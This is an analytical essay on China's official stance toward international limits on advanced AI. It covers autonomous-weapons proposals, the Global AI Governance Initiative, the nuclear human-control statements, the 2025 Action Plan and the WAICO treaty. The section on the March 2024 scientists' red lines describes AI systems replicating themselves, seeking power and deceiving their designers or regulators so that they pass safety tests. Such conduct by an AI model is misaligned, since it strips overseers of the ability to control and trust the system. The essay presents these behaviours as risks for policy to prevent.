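# The Chinese government's official position on international limits for advanced AI

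## Which texts state Beijing's position, and what would count as a limit

Since the late 2010s, the Chinese government has discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence, and who should write the rules for it, at the United Nations and in diplomatic papers, technical guidance for companies and speeches by President Xi Jinping. Most of the world's leading AI systems come from the United States and China, so an international limit on such systems would have little effect without China's participation. An international limit is a rule, agreed between countries, that bans or caps the development or use of a specified kind of AI, as the biological and chemical weapons treaties do for those weapons.

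Beijing's position is hard to determine because few of the many people in China who talk about AI risk speak for the state. Official language also includes phrases that can sound like prohibitions in English but don't forbid anything specific.

### Who speaks for the government

Foreign reporters have often misjudged which texts state Beijing's position. In December 2016, after President-elect Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president, the Guardian ran a headline saying that Chinese "state media" had urged Beijing to plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in the Global Times, a mass-market newspaper. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) counters such headlines with a ranking by Alice L. Miller, a former CIA analyst and scholar of China's elite politics, which Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment had published in a footnote. Miller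 ranks comments by their issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy, with speeches by top leaders and official statements by ministry spokespeople carrying the most weight.

The ranking has gaps. An earlier version on the group blog 88 Bar, *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports*, notes that Miller and Swaine focused on relations with the United States, not domestic affairs, and that their lists were incomplete. The China Project did not discuss regulators or standards committees, which matter a good deal for AI. Miller's rule still suggests that these bodies rank below the foreign ministry, at least on what China would accept in an agreement with other states.

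Xi's own words rank first among the texts on AI. In the keynote that opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance"), Xi (2026) called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for better measures against loss of control. The summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept the phrase about human control but dropped the sentence about loss of control, so anyone relying on the summary would not learn that Xi had raised it.

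The foreign ministry comes next, with its policy papers, press briefings and statements at the UN. It now has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, whose answers to reporters before the Shanghai conference appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). The ministry takes its wording from the top leadership. On 15 September 2026 a spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about AI risk by repeating Xi's July sentence on loss of control almost character for character. The repetition is clear in the Chinese text, which TMTPost's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* took from the state broadcaster CCTV. English readers could easily miss it, because the state news agency translated the sentence afresh in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo's reply has the ministry's authority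 in either outlet because he speaks for the ministry, which a Xinhua writer publishing a commentary does not.

Guidance from regulators and standards committees ranks lower. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, works partly through a standards committee called TC260. The committee's main text on the subject is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Such guidance is good evidence of which dangers Chinese officials and engineers recognise, but a standards committee cannot commit China to anything abroad.

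State newspapers and scholars carry the least authority, except that People's Daily editorials are highly authoritative because the paper represents the Communist Party's Central Committee. The paper also runs commentaries under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China". Swaine first treated these as quasi-authoritative and later as non-authoritative, though near the top of that group. Miller described the Global Times as a commercial paper that is subordinate to the People's Daily but does not represent it. The Global Times attack on calls to slow AI development is therefore not Beijing's reply to those calls. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell, told The China Project that such pieces indicate domestic pressure that the government may be under and allows to exist, and that they show the bounds of acceptable debate.

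The risk of mistaking a speaker's view for Beijing's is greater with scholars, because some are eminent and speak at official meetings. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in July 2023, Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that AI might cause human extinction. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, said that the world must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". Only Zhang spoke for China. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, includes both men, along with Xi and TC260, in its compilation *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI labels each speaker correctly, but a reader who skims the list could attribute Zeng's warning to the government.

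### Control, loss of control, bottom line, red line

Human control (人类控制, *renlei kongzhi*) is the principle that people must always be able to direct an AI system, stop it and answer for what it does. Chinese officials state it as a goal without a technical test. Zhang came closer to one in 2023, when he asked that mankind keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", in the translation MIRI quotes. His wording does not specify who holds the button, how quickly a system must stop, or how a developer would show beforehand that it will.

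Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The Chinese term is an everyday word, also used for a skidding car, and Zhang compared the danger to a runaway wild horse. Xi's sentence says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly the measures against loss of control have to improve, but it does not set a point at which anyone must stop building.

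A bottom line (底线, *dixian*) is a minimum of security that must be maintained. Xi in July and Guo in September both used the phrase 筑牢安全底线 (*zhulao anquan dixian*), roughly "firmly build the bottom line of security". The official translation of Xi has "strengthen the line of security", while Xinhua has Guo "holding on to the bottom line of security", so English readers may not realize that the two used the same phrase. Xi listed laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means of building this bottom line. A researcher quoted in the state newspaper China Daily defined it as national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. These are all things to protect, and the definition doesn't specify any act that someone must refrain from.

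A red line (红线, *hongxian*) is a named act or capability that is prohibited for everyone. A CCTV interviewer used the word in this ordinary sense in September 2026, saying that new guidance on open-source models had "drawn a red line" (划出了红线) by spelling out prohibited conduct. 华侨网 reprinted the interview as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 campaign with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked for more: that governments agree to prohibit specific uses and behaviours, and that they enforce the prohibitions.

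The gap between the two terms shows up in a concrete case. At the briefing on 15 September a reporter asked how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. According to the text in TMTPost, Guo answered that China was committed to the bottom line of security, was improving its laws and ethical rules, and would guard against abuse and malicious use. He named no ability that an AI model must not have. (China is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids the weapons themselves, whatever tools their makers use.)

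A rule to keep the bottom line of security is weaker than a named prohibition, because whoever keeps the bottom line also decides when something has fallen below it. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and keeps it on a locked server. If the rule is that nobody may build a model with that ability, the laboratory has broken it by the time training ends, and an outsider can show this by testing the model. Under the bottom-line rule, there may be no breach. The laboratory will cite the lock, its government may find that good enough, and a foreign government can't point to anything in the text that either has violated.

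The looser wording has some merit. Weng (2025), in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, argued that a fixed safety threshold for AI either holds the technology back or stops protecting people once conditions change, and proposed thresholds that adjust. But the article, written by a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, also shows how much a bottom line could contain. Weng proposes physical cut-off devices that work independently of an AI system's algorithms, monthly audits for models that can write code on their own, and a mechanism that could freeze certain functions of similar systems worldwide if an extreme risk is discovered in one region. Weng calls the result a bottom line that nobody may cross.

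A text contains a red line only if it names a forbidden act, whether it uses the word *hongxian* ("red line") or *dixian* ("bottom line"). Weng's scheme is a scholar's proposal in an academic journal, and Weng's position at a Party school does not make it policy.

### Four questions for every text

Since the vocabulary is an unreliable guide, it is better to ask what a text would require of somebody.

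1. Does it name a capability? "Able to copy itself to another computer" is a capability, and engineers can test for it. "Unsafe" is a verdict, and two governments can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.
2. Does it forbid development, or only use? A ban on use lets a state build a system and hold it in reserve. That may be tolerable for a weapon that does nothing until someone gives an order. It helps much less against loss of control, where the trouble could start during training or testing, before anybody has decided to use the system.
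3. Does it bind states? A treaty in force does. Speeches, declarations and guidance do not, although a government that ignores its own words may pay for it in credibility. It also matters who has the duty. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the task of ensuring human control falls to "R&D entities", meaning those who do the research and development.
4. Does it provide for checking? The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons and has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one, with the right to enter factories.

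To count as an international limit, a text must specify a kind of AI and bind at least one state. A limit that covers only how AI is used, or that nobody can verify, still counts but is less useful.

### A full red line: the scientists' list of March 2024

For comparison, it helps to have a text that was meant as a list of red lines from the start. One came out of Beijing, though not out of the government. On 10 and 11 March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met there for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risks from AI. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the event with the Beijing Academy of AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed five red lines and called the list non-exhaustive:

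- Autonomous replication or improvement: without explicit approval and help from humans, no AI system should be able to make copies of itself or make itself better. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
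- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The items on replication, cyberattacks and deception use the words "be able to", so they prohibit the ability itself, whether or not anyone ever uses it. A developer would have to avoid building a system with that ability. The item on power seeking prohibits actions instead. The item on deception also matters for enforcing the other four, because a model that can deceive its examiners could pass every test for them.

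Even so, the wording leaves a lot open. To apply "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", someone would have to set a numerical threshold or judge each case. The rule on self-improvement has an exception for human approval and assistance, so a company would comply if its engineers took part in each round of improvement and approved it, no matter how quickly the rounds followed one another.

The statement names capabilities and covers development. Because its signatories are scientists, it does not bind any state, but they described a system that would. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and a country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Multilateral agreements would add enforcement.

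IDAIS said developers should have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines, for instance by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The signatories also wrote that methods for applying the red lines still needed developing, and asked developers and government funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* kept the Beijing list as a standard that developers should show their national authorities they meet, and suggested an international body that could set verification standards.

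The Chinese government did not sign the Beijing statement. The signatories were individuals, and the newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 of them. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Fu was the closest to a government official among the Chinese signatories. The newsletter also counts UK government officials among the signatories, but their signatures did not make the statement British policy.

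On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials or report any commitment from them.

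## From the weapons proposals of 2018 to the nuclear statement of 2024

China has proposed a ban on one kind of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

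### The 2018 call for a ban on use

On 13 April 2018, at the end of a week of talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States all rejected negotiations on new law at the same meeting, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which added China to its list of 26 countries in favour of a ban, but with an asterisk. When the campaign asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said use, but not development or production.

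That proposal would have banned only the use of such weapons, so an army could still develop, produce and stockpile them. On the day China announced it, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, took the timing as a sign that the ban was unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own. But the two announcements were consistent, because the proposal allowed countries to build these weapons.

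China's support for a treaty had also wavered. In December 2016 it backed a binding protocol modelled on the one for blinding lasers. Its April 2018 position paper, submitted a few days before the announcement, dropped that and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". Kania suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate, because it let China side with the campaigners, keep its own options open and put pressure on democracies whose voters care more about the issue. Kania also doubted that the Chinese military, which centralises command tightly, would want a weapon it could not control. If so, Beijing probably meant the offer but was giving up very little.

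### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China came back with a fuller proposal in August 2022. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sorts autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics, which China had already listed in its 2018 paper as the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon:

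1. Lethality: it carries a payload big enough to kill, and the means to deliver it.
2. Autonomy: humans neither intervene nor exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

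The proposed prohibition covers weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable weapons.

A hypothetical example is a drone that carries an explosive charge. After launch, it searches an area for armoured vehicles, recognises them with an onboard model and dives at them without human approval. An operator watches the flight on a screen and can recall the drone until the last seconds. The drone's software does not change during the mission.

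The drone is lethal, so it meets the first criterion. It probably fails the second, which requires an absence of human control during the entire task. No human chooses the target, but someone supervises throughout and could step in. It fails the third because the operator can recall it, the fourth because it looks for one class of target, and the fifth because it doesn't learn. The ban covers only weapons that meet all five criteria, so China would call the drone acceptable as long as it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough to satisfy the laws of war.

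If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer recall the drone, which keeps searching for targets. China's text doesn't specify whether the means of stopping a weapon has to survive jamming. If it does, the drone now meets the second and third criteria, but it still falls outside the ban because it neither kills indiscriminately nor evolves. It can hardly count as acceptable either, since people can't suspend it at any time. The working paper has no rule for weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable, and a fire-and-forget weapon with no radio link would be in that position from the moment of launch.

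This is the main objection to the Chinese definition. Kania raised it about the 2018 list, arguing that a ban on weapons with all these characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise all other weapons, including a highly autonomous one with a shutdown switch. In 2011, the Chinese military's own dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition fits the drone above quite well. The fourth criterion narrows the ban further, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that nobody can aim at a military target, so a treaty on China's terms would mostly ban the use of weapons that are already illegal to use.

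China calls the five "basic characteristics" and says the list is not exhaustive. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would narrow the ban rather than widen it.

Members of the Chinese delegation have denied that the definition is narrow, according to researchers who interviewed them and are quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The delegates said that technology was advancing so quickly that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. In the working paper, China adds that a broader discussion would make agreement harder, and that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. A reconnaissance drone, for instance, may fly itself without raising any humanitarian concern.

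These are fair points about timing and negotiability. The blinding-laser protocol is narrow, and states agreed on it. But the delegates' reply doesn't explain why a weapon should need all five characteristics to be banned. Someone who fears weapons without human oversight could propose banning any lethal weapon that nobody can stop, relying on the third characteristic alone.

In 2022, China again proposed the blinding-laser protocol as the model. The protocol bans states from using or transferring such lasers, but not from developing or producing them. The working paper refers to prohibiting the weapons themselves and doesn't repeat the "use only" of 2018, so Beijing's position may have changed. But a treaty that followed the protocol closely would still allow development and production, as the delegation's 2018 position did.

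Still, the third and fifth criteria, on termination and evolution, come close to describing loss of control. China has therefore included such characteristics in a proposed prohibition at least once, but only for machines that carry a lethal payload. An AI model on a server would not be covered, however hard it was to stop. The fifth criterion would also need to be more precise before anyone could apply it. A reader commenting on the forum post asked whether it is too vague for AI agents that have an external memory, and China invited more specific tests for autonomy and evolution.

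Beijing has said less about the ban since then. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW members' meeting that November, calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and supports further expert talks, but doesn't propose a prohibition. In its arms-control white paper of the same month, on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, the government requires that all relevant weapons systems be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". In the section on military AI, it asks for a governance framework but not a ban, whereas in the section on outer space it calls a legally binding treaty "the fundamental solution" and points to a draft it wrote with Russia.

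The UN talks have not forced China to choose. In November 2026 the participants agreed to more talks and left open whether any future measures would bind them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The weapons papers concern machines with warheads, while the Global AI Governance Initiative covers AI in general. Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Circulation informs other governments of a text but does not require them to vote on it or accept it.

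The Initiative consists of a short preamble and eleven paragraphs of suggestions. Its sentence on human control is in the fifth of these, in a passage on testing. It says research and development entities should make AI more explainable and predictable, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. Governments would presumably have to supervise these laboratories and companies, but the Initiative doesn't oblige them to stop one that can't show it has control of its AI. It also says states should "promote" a system for testing AI according to levels of risk, but it doesn't define the levels or name one at which development must end.

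The Initiative does address states in its sentence on military AI, which asks all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" to research, development and application. Unlike the 2018 call for a weapons ban, this request covers development, but it asks only for an attitude, which any military could claim to have. The 2022 working paper and the 2025 white paper use the same two adjectives. The white paper traces the idea to the Initiative and to the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

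The Initiative is firmer where Beijing uses the word "oppose". It opposes:

- using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, interfere in other countries' affairs and social systems, or endanger their sovereignty
- drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development
- creating barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures"
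- stealing, leaking or otherwise illegally collecting personal information

All of these are things that people or governments do with AI, or to each other over AI, rather than abilities that a system must not have. The second and third plainly refer to American policy, since the United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China the day before Xi spoke. Countries are also urged to work together to prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI.

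Another sentence gives all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "equal rights to develop and use AI". I don't think this wording rules out all limits, because a limit can apply equally to every country. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, imposes the same ban on all its members.

The principle is an argument against an arrangement in which a few advanced countries keep the strongest systems to themselves. The Initiative also calls on developers to share AI under open-source terms. That would complicate any cap on capabilities, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

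Judged by the four questions, the Initiative is a weak limit. It names no forbidden capability, does not ban the development or use of any kind of system, and binds no state. It calls for AI that people can review and trace, but gives no foreign or international body the right to inspect. China does accept foreign inspectors in other fields. According to the 2025 white paper, it had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites.

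The last paragraph of the Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, an idea that later took shape outside the UN as the World AI Cooperation Organization. On the day of the launch, a spokesperson listed the institution and the opposition to exclusive groups among the initiative's "core components" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The spokesperson left out the sentences on human control and military AI, and kept only a general wish for AI to be "controllable".

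### What China accepted at Bletchley

Two weeks later, on 1 November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It concerned "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They agreed that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that problems might arise from unintended failures of control as well as from misuse. This was a blunter description of the danger than the Initiative's, which had mentioned only "unpredictable risks" in general.

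The signatories responded with modest promises to study the risks together and develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The declaration does not limit AI capabilities and is not legally binding. At the summit, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who represented China, repeated the Initiative's position that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI.

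China has been less willing to sign the declarations of the summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. It endorsed the general call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in September 2024, which about 60 countries supported, or the declaration from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, which the United States also declined to sign. Beijing's preference for UN forums may be part of the reason, although it endorsed the Hague text despite that preference. In the white paper, it objects to rules written by "certain country blocs".

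### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Using the Initiative's wording, they also called for the prudent and responsible development of military AI. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it.

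The sentence is narrow, but on its subject it is clearer than anything in the Initiative, because it identifies a decision that states must not hand to a machine. It still lets them use AI in the steps before that decision, such as detecting a missile launch, assessing the attack or recommending a response. A president with six minutes to decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendation to retaliate would still formally be in control.

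The statement is not legally binding. The two governments reported it in their accounts of the meeting but signed no treaty, and neither can inspect the other's command software. The statement's effect depends on whether later leaders stand by it.

The nearest thing to a reaffirmation came in November 2026, when Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the two leaders and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared there that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it, and they announced no arms-control commitments. The declaration concerns whether to fight a nuclear war, not who, or what, may decide to start one, which is the subject of the sentence from Lima.

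The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a separate understanding on AI between Trump and Xi. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says in one version that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and in another that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but either version would presumably cover a nuclear strike. Both call for human involvement, which is weaker than the human control in the 2024 statement. This is an American official's account of what Xi accepted, so it is poor evidence for Beijing's exact position. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

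## The 2025 Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The conference published the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. By the end of July 2026, 37 countries had signed WAICO's founding treaty.

### What the Action Plan asks for

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly a programme for spreading AI. Countries would build data centres and clean power, share data, use AI in industry and public services, support open-source communities and train people in developing countries. The plan's second point encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and the removal of technology barriers.

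The tenth point covers safety. Under it, governments and companies would assess risks promptly, test AI systems, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. They would also "explore" tiered management, which puts stricter duties on riskier systems, and traceability, which makes it possible to follow the misuse of an AI service back to its source.

A tiered scheme can include a ban. The top tier of the European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits practices such as social scoring. The Action Plan has no such tier, and it leaves open how many tiers there should be and who would assign systems to them.

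Other parts of the plan include some of what an international limit would need. The twelfth point mentions "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country would accept another's test results. If two governments agreed to ban building models that can copy themselves to other computers, mutual recognition could give each a reason to trust the other's tests. But the plan offers these platforms as help for developing countries, alongside joint laboratories and training courses, and doesn't specify any test result that would require a developer to stop. The fifth point calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which implies that some technology is too sensitive to share, but it doesn't specify which.

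The plan's English text includes the word "controllability" but not the phrase "human control". This isn't a translation error, because the Chinese version that China (2025) submitted to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in November 2025 includes 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") but none of the Chinese terms for human control, loss of control, bottom line or red line. "Controllable" is a weaker idea than "human control" because a system can be controllable without anyone controlling it. The plan also doesn't prohibit any capability.

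This was probably not a retreat. China's submission also contained the 2023 Initiative, including its sentence on human control, and Xi used the phrase again in July 2026. The plan's formula of safety, reliability, controllability and fairness had already appeared in the Shanghai Declaration, which the same annual conference issued in July 2024. The declaration mentioned "human decision-making and supervision" only as the basis for using AI to guard against AI risks.

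The Action Plan's eleventh point calls the UN "the main channel" and supports two UN bodies that did not yet exist, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Beijing wanted them to start work early and hold "meaningful discussions", especially on safe, fair and inclusive development. It didn't ask the scientists to identify capabilities that are too dangerous to build, or the diplomats to negotiate rules. China had been more specific in September 2024, when its plan for AI capacity-building supported a worldwide framework under the UN for assessing safety risks, with common standards. The Action Plan asks for a "widely recognized" safety framework but doesn't make any institution responsible for it.

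The Action Plan does worse on the four questions than the 2022 proposal on autonomous weapons, which described something that states should prohibit. The plan names no forbidden capability and bans neither development nor use. It is addressed to "all parties", but no state signed it and nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

Two months after the plan appeared, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Beijing may have answered the campaign directly, but its main texts of the following year show no sign of an answer. The November submission reprinted documents from before the campaign, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's view of the idea. Xi's speech in July 2026 is better evidence because he had had ten months to take up the request. He named no prohibited capability in it.

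### From Li Qiang's proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in his speech to the 2025 conference. Li offered to help coordinate AI regulation and to share China's advances. Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* described the move as China positioning itself as an alternative to the United States. Three days before the speech, the Trump administration had released a plan to expand American AI exports to allies.

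Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Xi took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, and that officials recalled this at a government press conference the following June. By June 2026, China was hurrying to have the organisation ready for the next Shanghai conference.

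Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories and notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

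SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists all 37 signatories by region in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, South Africa and Serbia, but not India, any EU country or any member of the G7 group of rich democracies. SESEC calls them all members, although signing a treaty that requires ratification does not by itself make a country a party to it.

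### What WAICO can decide

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

1. to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all
2. to expand international cooperation and build an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development
3. to narrow the gap in access to AI technologies and services
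4. to address the risks of AI collectively and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy

Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear arsenals, the two subjects on which China has come closest to accepting a limit. The organisation's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, building skills, encouraging open-source work and cooperating with other international organisations. The function closest to making rules is to "align and coordinate" development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, which does not require any country to ban anything.

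WAICO has two organs: a Council of all the member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of its members present to do business and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can adopt a decision with the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, a quorum is 20, and 14 votes are enough if only those 20 attend and all of them vote. (Magliveras says 13, but that is just short of two thirds.) With 37 members, a quorum would be 25, and 17 votes would be enough under the same conditions. China has no veto under this rule, so the other members could outvote it.

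The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. Magliveras warns that with three members the quorum would be two, and that a single vote could then carry a decision. That would happen only if the other member present abstained, because if both voted, a two-thirds majority would require both votes. Even so, until more countries ratify, a very small group could settle the organisation's budget and procedures.

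Magliveras also thinks that WAICO could one day produce binding principles and guidelines on AI without a new treaty. This seems optimistic, because under the provisions Magliveras describes, members don't promise to carry out the Council's decisions. If it banned members from training models that can copy themselves to other computers, the Secretariat would have no right to examine a laboratory or a model. The Council could appoint a group of testers, since it may create subsidiary bodies, but they could examine laboratories and models only by invitation. A member that disliked the ban could leave with a year's notice.

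The rule would also not cover the American companies that build most of the strongest models. China is the only signatory with companies close to that level, so a limit adopted by WAICO would in practice restrict only China. Beijing has little reason to want one while the United States remains outside. It could use the organisation to publicly accept limits and invite others to follow, but nothing in the four purposes suggests that it intended this.

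The agreement does better than the Action Plan on the third question, because it is a treaty and will bind the states that ratify it. But the duties it imposes are those of membership, such as paying annual contributions. It does not prohibit any capability, restrict development or use, or set up inspections.

### Chinese influence and the UN

Critics worry more about WAICO spreading China's approach to AI governance than about what it might forbid. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 calls WAICO an example of China's "parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership". Caster argues that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing forum. By training officials, setting technical standards and bringing governments together,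 it can gradually make China's approach seem normal, including the idea that each state may control information as it sees fit. Members can then promote that approach in more influential forums.

WAICO's Shanghai headquarters and its funding add to China's influence in the organisation. Besides members' dues, WAICO may accept funds from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its purposes. Chinese AI companies would be obvious donors.

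Beijing replies that WAICO supports the UN and answers a demand from poorer countries. The agreement lists convergence with the UN's work on AI among the organisation's functions. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, described the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Guterres gave this some support in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needs "a seat at the table". But the Initiative envisaged an institution to be discussed within the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN.

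The argument that developing countries need a voice is a good objection to governing AI through groups of rich states. Only 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit, and most of WAICO's signatories had no part in writing the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mainly wealthy. However, the argument is a weak reason for a body separate from the UN, where all of these countries already have a seat and can take part in the Global Dialogue.

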